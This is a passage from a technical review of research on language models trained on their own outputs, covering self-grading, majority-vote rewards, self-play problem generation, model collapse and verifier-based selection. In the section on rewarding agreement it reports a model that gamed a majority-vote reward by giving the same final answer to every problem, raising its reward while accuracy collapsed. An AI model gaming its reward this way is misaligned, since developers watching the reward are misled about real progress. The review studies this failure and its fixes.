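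The grader improved with training, which makes the early plateau more surprising. Qi and colleagues gave the 4B model 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers to judge. Before training, it accepted 26 of the correct answers and 21 of the incorrect ones, so only 55% of the answers it accepted were right. After one round, it accepted 31 correct answers and 9 incorrect ones, so 78% were right. But a balanced sample doesn't show how well the model grades the mistakes it still makes after training, which may be the ones it accepts as correct.

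Model size made a large difference. Gemma 3 12B rose from 47.5% to 52.8% in one round of criticising and rewriting, nearly matching the 53.6% it reached in one round with true answers. The 1B model started at 7.8% and barely improved in its best version, while its worst version fell to 5.6%. When the 4B model rewrote 100 attempts once, it corrected 27 wrong answers but made 12 right ones wrong. For the 1B model, the two numbers were close. The 12B result suggests that a good enough grader can replace the answer key for one round. It doesn't show that the gap stays small over several rounds, and the 4B model fell further behind training with true answers as the rounds continued.

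Qi and colleagues conclude that self-grading is mostly sharpening. Over three rounds, the 4B model's pass@1 on the test puzzles rose by 13 points, while its pass@32 stayed at about 78%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a puzzle with n people has only 2ⁿ possible answers, and random guessing would solve about 60% of the test puzzles within 32 attempts. On 500 competition mathematics problems, where guessing helps much less, pass@32 also stayed flat, at about 94%, but pass@1 rose only from 75.8% to 78.3%, so there was little improvement for sharpening to explain.

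The smaller gain on mathematics may come from the training problems, which included proofs and open-ended science questions. The researchers suspect the model couldn't tell plausible but flawed solutions from sound ones. Adding self-graded examples helped up to about 20,000, but two of the test scores fell slightly at 40,000.

### Rewarding agreement

Shafayat and colleagues used majority voting to set the reward in reinforcement learning. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each of 16 mathematics problems. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer to that problem and 0 otherwise. They compared this with the same training using true answers to set the reward. They trained on three sets of problems and tested on three separate sets of competition problems.

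Early in training, the self-graded model and the model trained on true answers scored almost the same. On all three training sets, the self-graded model peaked at about twice the starting model's score. On two of the sets, this matched the peak of the model trained on true answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the self-graded model peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the other model's final score. Its accuracy then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

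The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This earns the highest possible reward, because all 32 answers agree. In the example with 100 problems, accuracy levelled off at 70% because each problem kept its own most common answer. But a real network shares its weights across problems, and on a hard set, learning to give the same answer every time can be easier than learning to solve the problems.

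The model's own reward jumped just as its accuracy fell. A developer who saw only the reward would have thought training had suddenly started going very well.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding out 1% of DAPO was enough, but the loop then has an outside check.
- They calculated the majority answers once, with the starting model, and never updated them. This gave stable training and about the same performance, so updating the answers during training had brought little benefit.
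- They trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. Performance kept improving over three passes through the data and reached a level comparable to training on the true answers to all of DAPO. Choosing problems by how often the model agreed with itself worked too, and needed no true answers.

The model also didn't collapse when it trained on just the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, without their answers. It quickly settled on one answer to each problem. After that, every attempt earned the same reward, so its accuracy stopped changing.

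Some self-graded loops stop improving without collapsing. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, report that a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model rose from 37.1% to 40.3% over three rounds, and a 7-billion-parameter one from 45.3% to 50.6%. Further rounds brought very small gains or losses. They attribute this to errors in the self-made answers, which accumulate as each round trains on the results of earlier ones.

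Majority voting works only when answers are short enough to match. For essays or research ideas, a model has to judge quality directly, and it is easily misled. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or a confident tone could distract from quality. Without explicit criteria, the models picked the better answer 36% to 54% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%, so a training loop that relied on these judgements would mostly reward style. With written criteria for each case, the models picked the better answer 64% to 84% of the time.

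### Problems the model writes itself

Several recent systems use one model as both a proposer, which writes new problems, and a solver, so they don't need a fixed list of problems. The provers that write their own conjectures use the same idea, and Lean checks every proof. Systems without a proof checker need another source of correct answers.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) check a model's answers by running code. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and Python calculates the output. Suppose the program reverses a word and adds its length, so that "cat" becomes "tac3". The solver may have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that produces "tac3", or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python checks the result each time, so the model can't get a wrong answer accepted and the loop isn't closed.

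The "zero" in the name means that this stage of training used no human-written problems, but the starting models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code. Average scores on programming and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Although the problems were all about code, the 7-billion-parameter model's average in mathematics rose by 15.2 points.

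In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) train the solver on its own majority answers rather than on answers checked by running a program, so the loop is fully closed. They report that, over three rounds, Qwen3-4B gained 6.49 points in mathematics and Qwen3-8B gained 3.81 points on tests of general reasoning.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, gives the proposer a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, and the proposer writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The solver sees only the question. From a passage about the solar system, an early version of the proposer asked for the diameter of the Moon. Later in training, it used the same passage to describe an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse, and asked how far away the star was. The solver had to work out that the moon and the star must look equally large in the sky.

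The SPICE team also ran the other two systems from the same starting models. The scores are averages over 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| System | Source of the answers | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 35.8 | 43.0 |
| R-Zero | The solver's majority vote | 39.5 | 46.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Running Python | 40.7 | 46.5 |
| SPICE | Documents | 44.9 | 48.7 |

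The closed loop gained least on both models, though it nearly matched Absolute Zero on the larger one. Most of R-Zero's gain on the smaller model came from two tests, including grade-school word problems, where the score rose from 72.6% to 90.5%. Scores on the three sets of competition problems fell slightly.

These systems may also add less than their names suggest. Qi and colleagues tested the published 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero models on grade-school problems, and both scored 83% to 84%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size that had gone through its developer's ordinary training, scored 90.2%. The comparison isn't controlled, because Absolute Zero started from models without that training.

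### Problems of middling difficulty

All three systems give the proposer little or no reward for problems that the solver always or never solves, but they differ between those extremes. If p is the share of the solver's attempts that match the accepted answer, the proposer's reward is

- 1 − p in Absolute Zero, or 0 if p is 0 or 1
- 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5| in R-Zero
- exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02) in SPICE.

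With eight attempts per problem, this gives:

| Matching attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for problems that the solver rarely gets right, while R-Zero and SPICE give it for problems that the solver gets right half the time. The evidence on which is better conflicts. The SPICE team tried all three rules in their own system and got final scores of 40.7 with Absolute Zero's rule, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with their own. But when Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, put R-Zero's rule into Absolute Zero, its final accuracy fell by 2%.

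Errors in the accepted answers could explain the difference. A problem is hard if the solver almost never matches Python's output, but if the solver almost never matches an answer that a model took from a document, the answer may instead be wrong. Giving the highest reward to the rarest matches would then encourage the proposer to write questions with wrong answers. Neither team tested this explanation, and Chae and colleagues used different starting models.

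### Why these loops stall

R-Zero has a built-in conflict between difficulty and accuracy. Its proposer gets the highest reward for problems that split the solver's votes, but the majority answer is least reliable on those problems. As the proposer gets better at finding them, more of the training answers should be wrong. According to Liu and colleagues, R-Zero starts to decline after three or four rounds, as the accuracy of the majority answers it trains on falls from 79% to 63%.

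Absolute Zero doesn't have this problem, but it also shows signs of a limit. Chae and colleagues compared its trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with the models they started from. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but with many attempts the starting models did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Reinforcement learning with human-written problems often produces the same pattern of higher pass@1 without higher pass@k, so having the model write its own problems doesn't seem to avoid it.

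The proposer still improved during training. Chae and colleagues collected 800 of its problems from different stages and found that later ones were harder to solve. SPICE's proposer improved in the same way. A solver saved at step 200 saw its success rate fall from 55% to 35% on problems from later proposers. The solver also improved during training, as its success rate on problems from the step-200 proposer rose from 55% to 85%.

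Problems can get harder without becoming more varied. In Absolute Zero, the model's outputs became steadily more predictable during training. They stayed more varied when the researchers stopped training the proposer, probably because only the solver's training was then narrowing them. Yu and colleagues see a related danger in proposers that return to topics the solver has already mastered. The high success rate looks healthy, but the solver is learning very little.

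Even very capable models write repetitive problems without outside material. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 questions each and measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct kinds of question. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored highest, at 12.0. Drawing on a whole collection of 175 example tasks raised the score to 29.1, above the collection's own 20.0.

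### Bringing in new information

Documents can supply both variety and answers. When SPICE ran without them but kept the rest of the loop, its final score was 40.7 instead of 43.9. The choice of documents also affected what the solver learned. It averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning with mathematical documents alone, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 with general documents alone. If the loop were only bringing out abilities the model already had, the subject of the documents should have mattered much less.

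A stronger model can also supply new problems, but in SPICE's tests this worked less well than SPICE itself. When the much larger Qwen3-32B wrote the questions without adapting to the solver, Qwen3-4B reached 43.0, compared with 44.9 under SPICE. Qwen3-8B reached 45.6 with the larger model's questions, below even R-Zero's 46.3. SPICE was still improving when its training ended after 640 steps, so the run was too short to tell whether documents prevent the plateau or only postpone it.

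Language models can also learn from a different system's self-play. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing programs on board games by expert iteration and recorded their searches, including the chosen move, the alternatives and the likely replies. The researchers replayed the records under the rules of each game to check that they were valid, turned them into written reasoning, and trained language models on the result. Qwen3-4B's average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although it had trained only on board games, and its win rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%. Other starting models gained different amounts.

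The language model played no part in generating this data, so its own mistakes could not get into the answers.

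## Model collapse: training repeatedly on unselected output

When each model trains on everything the previous one wrote, the usual result is model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy that worsens each round. The improvement curve then falls, even though the loop produces as much data as before. This differs from self-grading, in which the model discards some of its answers.

### A normal distribution fitted to its own samples

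The simplest case needs no neural network. Take n measurements from a normal distribution, such as people's heights, and fit a normal curve to them by calculating their mean m and their variance

s² = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − m)².

Suppose we fit a normal curve to n measurements, discard the measurements, draw n new numbers from the curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is slightly low on average, because a sample's points lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. The expected variance is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round. With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left on average after 100 rounds, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

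Rare events disappear much faster than the variance. At the start, about one draw in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. With 37% of the variance left, the standard deviation is about 0.6 times its original size. If the mean has not moved, the same values are now almost five standard deviations away from it and occur about once in 1.4 million draws.

Correcting the variance formula by dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance constant, but *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If that factor were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, one round of each would leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the variance. The variance therefore shrinks in a typical run, while a few runs in which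 it grows enormously keep the average constant. For a version with a known mean, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) proves that the variance almost certainly ends up near zero, yet its expected squared error grows without limit.

Text behaves more like a list of separate items than a bell curve. Suppose 1% of the sentences in a collection mention a certain fact, and each round draws 100 sentences. The first generated set has a 37% chance of omitting the fact, and if it does, no later model can learn it. Shumailov and colleagues show that in this setting only one item eventually survives.

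Larger samples slow collapse. With a million samples per round, the expected variance of the normal curve takes about 693,000 rounds to halve. Increasing the sample size from round to round can keep the error bounded. When only a mean is being estimated and the variance is 1, each round adds 1 divided by its sample size to the expected squared error. With n samples every round, that error is T/n after T rounds. If the sample starts at n and doubles each round, the error never exceeds 2/n, but the twentieth generated sample has to be about a million times as large as the first real one. Xu, He and Cheng show that slower growth is enough, as long as the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds. Biased estimates need faster growth than unbiased ones.

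### A language model trained on its own text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the collection, the model then generated the next 64, producing an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on that collection, and so on for nine rounds.

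They measured the models' perplexity on real Wikipedia text, which is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of N tokens before seeing it. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing evenly among four options each time. Lower is better.

| Training data | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 115 |
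| Real text | 20 |
| Generated text only, later rounds | 28 |
| Generated text plus a random 10% of the real text | Slightly above the real-text level |

The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because the same paper also gives a mean perplexity of 34 for the model fine-tuned on real text. The runs that kept 10% of the real text also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real text may not be the only reason for their better results.

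A perplexity of 28 is still far better than 115, so the later models had learned much of the task from generated text alone, but the text they wrote got worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but recognisable paragraph on architecture. The fifth-round model listed languages, and the ninth-round model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the rounds, the models produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some very strange text that it would never have produced. When the researchers discouraged repeated phrases, perplexity doubled.

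The models generated their text with beam search, which probably made the collapse worse. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so unusual wording was already scarce in the first generated dataset.

### Adding to the real data instead of replacing it

In these experiments each generated collection replaced the one before. On the internet, new text joins the old text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases by training small language models from scratch each round on simple children's stories. The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests what happens to an original collection, whoever wrote it. These perplexities are calculated from the published losses:

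| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, data added | Round 4, data replaced | Round 10, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| The same, favouring likely words | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | about 19,000 |
| 126 million parameters | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | – |

When the researchers kept all the earlier data, perplexity fell slightly, possibly because the later models trained on a larger collection for more steps, not because the generated stories contained anything new. Size alone didn't prevent collapse. When the researchers replaced the earlier data but made each new collection as large as the accumulated one, the smallest model's perplexity still rose to 8.8 by the fourth round.

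The second row shows how much the choice of words matters. Favouring likely words is a kind of selection, but it relies on the model's own probabilities, so it removes rare material without correcting any mistakes.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference between adding and replacing with linear regression, in which a model estimates d coefficients from noisy examples. If each round replaces the data, the expected error after k rounds is k times the first round's error, because every new batch adds its own noise to what the previous model passed on. If the data accumulates, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the collection. Its noise moves the estimate by 1/i as much, and the effect on squared error is 1/i². The total error is therefore

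first-round error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first-round error. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original when data is replaced and 1.63 times when it accumulates. With replaced collections that grow to the same size, it is 5.2 times.

By then, only 1% of the accumulated data is real. The error stays low because the early generated batches came from models that were still close to the truth.

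Even so, keeping error bounded is a much weaker result than improving the model. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, point out that all the generated data derives from one batch of real data and can't contain more information about the world than that batch did. In the regression example, a developer who trained once on the real data and stopped would have done better than one who continued for 100 rounds.

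Generated data can help if new real data arrives each round but the old real data is no longer available, for example because a privacy law limits how long a company may keep it. The previous model's output carries some information from the lost data. He and colleagues find that with equal amounts of real and generated data, the best weight for the real data is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.618. When estimating a simple mean over repeated rounds, this weight brings the expected squared error to 38% below the error from using only the newest real batch.

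### Does accumulation only delay the decline?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier conclusion about mixing real and generated data. In their regression model, when there are many more examples than coefficients, the test error is approximately

σ² × d/n + p² × c².

Here σ² is the noise in the examples, n is the number of examples, p is the share that is generated, and c² measures how much the process that made the generated data differs from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so even if only 1% of the data is generated, adding more data eventually stops reducing the error.

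The level at which the error stops falling depends on the square of the generated share. With σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1, a share of 10% adds an error of 0.01, as much as the noise causes with 10,000 examples. A share of 1% adds 0.0001, as much as the noise causes with a million examples. A small share therefore mainly harms developers who have so much good data that little other error remains.

The experiments with language models support a weaker claim. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on mixtures of original and generated children's stories. The generated stories made the models improve more slowly as the amount of training text grew. The researchers expected the improvement to plateau, but the curves did not yet show this. A plateau did appear in simple image-recognition networks.

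Dohmatob and colleagues define collapse differently from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so their results conflict less than the titles suggest. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model collapses if its error keeps growing, while Dohmatob and colleagues say it collapses if more data stops helping. A model whose error settles 64% above its first-round level has therefore collapsed by Dohmatob's definition but not by Gerstgrasser's.

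Results from image models are a more direct objection. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models to generate faces, and the error kept rising even when new data was added to the old, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The later models still produced both men and women but stopped producing glasses and other accessories. In an earlier experiment on faces, Alemohammad and colleagues had concluded that keeping the real data "only delays the inevitable degradation". Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same curve as levelling off, but a few rounds of training can't settle whether a slowly rising curve will flatten.

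Variance may also be the wrong measure of collapse. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, argue that it shrinks too slowly to matter in practice, while image models stop producing anything new within a few rounds. They trained image generators on up to 32,768 small photographs, replacing the training data with generated images each round, and measured how far each generated image was from the nearest training image. This distance fell almost exponentially until the models were copying their training images. The images had gathered into many tight clusters, which are easy to memorise, although the clusters together still covered about the same range. Starting with more images delayed the copying. Shi and colleagues report the same tendency when they drew each round's training set from all the real and generated images so far.

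### Larger language models

Most of these models were tiny, and critics could reasonably ask whether a capable language model would also get worse. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested this with OLMo-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose original training data is public. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and then continued its training on them. The table shows the runs in which it wrote without any prompt. The score is an average over six tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning:

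| Round | Score, 7B | Perplexity, 7B | Score, 13B | Perplexity, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 11.34 | 64.5 | 9.32 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 11.65 | 64.2 | 9.96 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |

The one improvement, in the larger model's perplexity after the first round, is doubtful because perplexity rose from 10.50 to 10.60 in a separate comparison of the same two models. Starting each text with 3 or 64 tokens of real text didn't help either. Across all the settings, three rounds worsened results by 0.9 to 2.2 points, a steady decline but a much less severe one than in the model that produced nonsense about jackrabbits.

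Training on a billion tokens of real text instead raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3, so continued training alone did not cause the decline. The quality of the generated text is a more likely cause. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the original training text to the smaller model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third. Loss of variety was probably not the main problem over these three rounds, because a measure of the texts' variety showed no consistent relation to the test scores.

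Nakamura and colleagues also had the smaller model generate three times as much text and kept a third of it, chosen by the probability the model assigned to each text. Keeping the most probable, middle or least probable third gave average scores of 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, none above the model's starting score of 59.9. They conclude that when self-training succeeds, the gains come from the knowledge people build into the selection process. Their experiments show only that selecting by the model's own probabilities fails, since they didn't test an outside verifier.

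### What selection adds, and how accurate it must be

The same model can get worse by training on everything it writes and better by training on its checked answers, because checking changes the proportion of mistakes in the data. If a verifier accepts a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones, then

odds of a correct answer after selection = odds before × a/b.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, so the odds of a correct answer are 1.5. A verifier that accepts 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones doubles the odds to 3, so 75% of the accepted answers are correct. A verifier can make many mistakes and still improve the data, but one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often leaves the odds unchanged. When Gemma 3 4B first graded its own logic puzzles, its verdicts multiplied the odds by only about 1.2.

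Repeating the selection doesn't keep doubling the odds. As with majority voting, improvement stops once the remaining mistakes are ones that the verifier always accepts.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove a similar result for linear regression with a verifier that only accepts or rejects each example. If the number of accepted examples grows without limit, the model converges to the verifier's estimate of the truth. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the endpoint. Without a verifier, the model's errors drift at random.

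An invented example shows what this does to an improvement curve. The true value is 10, the verifier believes it is 11, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and 11:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 8 | 9.5 | 10.25 | 10.63 | 10.81 | 11 |
| Error | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 1 |

The model improves quickly for two rounds and then gets worse, though it remains better than it was at the start. If the model had started at 14, its error would have fallen steadily from 4 to 1 and levelled off there. The error can reach zero only if the verifier is unbiased. If the verifier's bias is larger than the model's initial error, the model ends up worse than it started.

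Yi and colleagues found the same pattern in a generator of handwritten digits. The generator started with 500 real images, and a second network, the verifier, selected the most realistic 10% of its output in each of 40 rounds. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's score on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better) improved to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Verifiers trained on fewer images led to an earlier plateau or a decline, and without a verifier the images degraded severely. The generator's gains therefore came indirectly, through the verifier's choices, from real images it had never trained on.

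In a test on news summaries, a 135-million-parameter language model was trained for 15 rounds on the one-eighth of its own summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Its score rose and then levelled off. When the model was trained on its summaries without selection, its score fluctuated around the starting level.

Findings differ on whether a verifier has to pass a definite threshold. The theory in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) predicts a sharp transition. The paper also reports that a model trained on 10 million unchecked examples did worse than the model that generated them, which had trained on one-fiftieth as many, and that better verification gave better models. Yi and colleagues instead find that performance changes smoothly with the verifier's bias. They attribute the difference to the earlier theory treating errors as random label noise, whereas a real model's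 errors follow from what it has learned.

An early rise in performance doesn't prove that a verifier is working, since some loops improve briefly without one. In *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun study a series of regression models, each trained on the previous model's answers to new questions. The first rounds average out noise left over from the original data, but further rounds also erase the real pattern.

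KataGo could train on its own games for years, while OPT-125m deteriorated within nine rounds, because the rules of Go decide every game correctly and search supplies better moves than the network would choose alone. However, a correct verifier doesn't protect variety. The answers of models trained with STaR-like methods became less varied, and Yi and colleagues noticed the same problem when their verifier rejected digits in unusual styles more often because the generator drew them less well.

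### Collapse in deployed models

The best-known evidence for collapse comes from experiments designed to produce it, with little or no fresh real data and no selection. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call it a practical risk wherever developers repeatedly reuse generated data, but they base that warning on experiments of this kind, such as those of Shumailov and Dohmatob. Commercial developers, by contrast, keep their older data, add new material and filter it, and they often use generated text because it has passed some check.

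Experiments closer to commercial training give mixed results. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on a mixture of natural text and text rephrased by a model did not make large language models worse. Mixtures with generated textbook-style text often made them worse, even when most of the text was natural. The result for rephrased text counts against the prediction that any generated text causes harm, but it doesn't establish what would happen after repeated rounds.

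Language models have continued to improve as generated text has spread across the internet, so a severe general collapse has not happened. A milder form would be harder to detect, because rare facts and unusual styles disappear first, and a model's average test score could keep rising while it lost them. To detect this, developers would have to test successive models on rare material and disclose how much of the training data was generated.

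## Do these curves look like industrial learning curves?

The results on self-generated experience come from nine kinds of training:

| Case | Verifier | Horizontal axis | Shape | Ceiling | What shifted the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | Rules of the game | Days, games or training steps | Steep at first, then nearly flat against time | Frequent draws in chess; unknown in Go | Residual blocks, a merged network |
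| Hex, Connect Four, Pentago | Rules of the game | Training compute | Straight Elo line | Perfect play | Larger networks |
| KataGo | Rules of Go | Training positions | Elo line with a slowly falling slope | Not reached | Lower learning rate, richer feedback, new network designs |
| Starpilot, Craftax | Game score | Training compute | Straight Elo line | Not clearly reached | Larger networks |
| STaR, ReST-EM, rStar-Math | Stored answers | Rounds | Usually flattens within a few rounds | Problems the model never solves | Hints, harder problems, search |
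| Theorem provers | Proof checker | Rounds or compute | Roughly log-linear | False or very hard statements | Self-written conjectures and variants |
| Reinforcement learning of language models | Stored answers or tests | Training steps or GPU-hours | Log-linear or S-shaped | Depends on the method | Numerical precision, batch size, more pretraining |
| Self-grading | The model's own votes or verdicts | Rounds or training steps | Short rise, then flat or falling | Mistakes the model can't recognise | True answers, documents |
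| Training on unselected output | None | Rounds | Falls | – | Keeping the old data, adding a verifier |

Improvement lasts longest where the verifier is reliable and the system can keep producing unfamiliar experience. Board games have both, so the table can't show which matters more. Results from the theorem provers suggest that a perfect verifier isn't enough, since plain expert iteration stalled when nearly every proof attempt failed.

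### Equal gains from equal multiples

The straight Elo lines share the main property of Wright's law, which is that equal gains need equal multiples of experience. Each doubling of output cuts the labour per aircraft by 20% on Wright's curve, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 220 Elo points in Connect Four, whatever the starting level.

The exponents are harder to compare. Wright's exponent for aircraft is about 0.32 and Jones's for Hex is 1.25, but they describe different quantities, so the fourfold difference doesn't mean that a Hex program learns four times as well as an aircraft factory. Wright's exponent describes labour, which has the same value wherever a factory saves it. If the labour per aircraft halves, the same workforce can build twice as many. Jones's describes playing strength, or the odds of winning a match, which nobody can convert into hours or money without knowing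 what a win is worth.

We can get closer to a fair comparison by asking what it costs to reach a fixed level of performance. In Hex, ten times more training compute let a program keep its rating with one-fifteenth of the compute during play. The exponent for compute per game is therefore log₁₀ 15, or about 1.18, and each doubling of training compute multiplies the compute per game by 2^(−1.18), or 0.44. The same conversion works for KataGo, whose developers estimate what a doubling of speed is worth in Elo, and for Ord's comparison of training and inference compute in OpenAI's models:

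| Case | What doubles | What falls | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (Wright) | Aircraft built | Labour per aircraft | 20% |
| B-17 bomber (Mishina) | Aircraft built | Labour per aircraft | 27.9% |
| Hex | Training compute | Compute per game | 56% |
| KataGo, 20 blocks | Training positions | Thinking time per move | 46% to 76% |
| OpenAI's o1 and o3 | Reinforcement-learning compute | Compute per answer | 29% |

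By this measure, the game programs improved faster per doubling than the aircraft factories, and OpenAI's models improved at about the same rate as Boeing's B-17 plant. The match with the B-17 plant is probably a coincidence. Ord's figure is based on a few points from published charts and may include the effect of improvements in the training method.

The Hex rate is surprisingly high. Jones had expected compute to improve play more during a match than during training, because search during a match only has to handle one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

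The two kinds of curve also differ in which costs they include. A factory sells the aircraft it learns from building, whereas an AI developer pays for millions of practice games that it does not sell. The fall in compute per game does not include the cost of those practice games.

### Where the likeness fails

AI systems can double their experience much faster than factories. If each doubling cut the B-17 plant's labour by 27.9%, the fall from 142,837 to 15,316 hours took nearly seven doublings over 35 months, or about five months each. The last doubling in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took 36 hours, about a hundredth of that time. This advantage disappears if the supply of compute stops growing. KataGo would now need more than five years for its next doubling, far longer than the B-17 plant needed.

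AI systems can also end up worse than they started. Gemma 3 1B's score on logic puzzles fell from 7.8% to 5.6% in its worst self-graded version, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model's average score dropped below its starting level when it trained on its own unselected text. By contrast, when labour per B-17 rose in late 1944, it reached only about a seventh of its level three years earlier. A factory can't drift far from what works because customers and inspectors reject aircraft that won't fly, but a model in a closed loop has no such check.

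The third difference is that many AI curves have a ceiling because of how researchers measure performance. Labour per aircraft can always halve again in Wright's formula, but a test score can't exceed 100%. Suppose a model scores 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5% after successive doublings of compute. Its error rate halves every time, which is Wright's law with a learning rate of 50%, but the score curve seems to level off because the gains shrink from 10 points to 5 to 2.5.

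The fitted formula can reinforce this impression. Khatri and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve over a power law because it gave more stable fits, and they usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run. However, their ceilings of 0.52 and 0.61 are well below the maximum score of 1, so that maximum alone can't explain them.

### Three ways to escape diminishing returns

A system could escape diminishing returns in three senses:

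- Equal amounts of extra experience could bring equal gains, so that the thousandth day of training helped as much as the tenth.
- Performance could keep rising without reaching a ceiling in the range that researchers measured.
- Better performance could speed up the supply of whatever produces further improvement.

Almost every curve fails the first test. KataGo's gain per day fell by a factor of about 270 during its third run. ReST-EM's score on its training problems rose by about the same amount each round, but its score on unseen mathematics problems rose by only 0.9 points in the last round. The share of training problems that rStar-Math solved rose faster in later rounds, but its developers were also adding search and improving the scoring.

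Hex is a more interesting case because the answer depends on the scale. With Jones's slope of 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, the first four units of compute on the straight part of the frontier give:

| Compute | Playing strength | Gain in strength | Elo | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 2.38 | 1.38 | 151 | 151 |
| 3 | 3.95 | 1.57 | 239 | 88 |
| 4 | 5.66 | 1.71 | 301 | 62 |

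Each extra unit adds more playing strength than the last but fewer Elo points, although both columns describe the same matches. Connect Four has an exponent of 0.55, so its returns diminish on both scales.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of overall AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, the way one degree Celsius always stands for the same rise in temperature. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or stalling need such a scale. Elo comes close for a single game, because a 100-point gap always means the same odds, but it can't compare progress in Go with progress in mathematics.

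Several curves pass the second test. KataGo has no known ceiling, Muse Spark's results rose log-linearly, and AlphaProof was still gaining at its largest budget. But Wright's law also has no ceiling, so a system can pass this test and still have to double its experience for each further gain.

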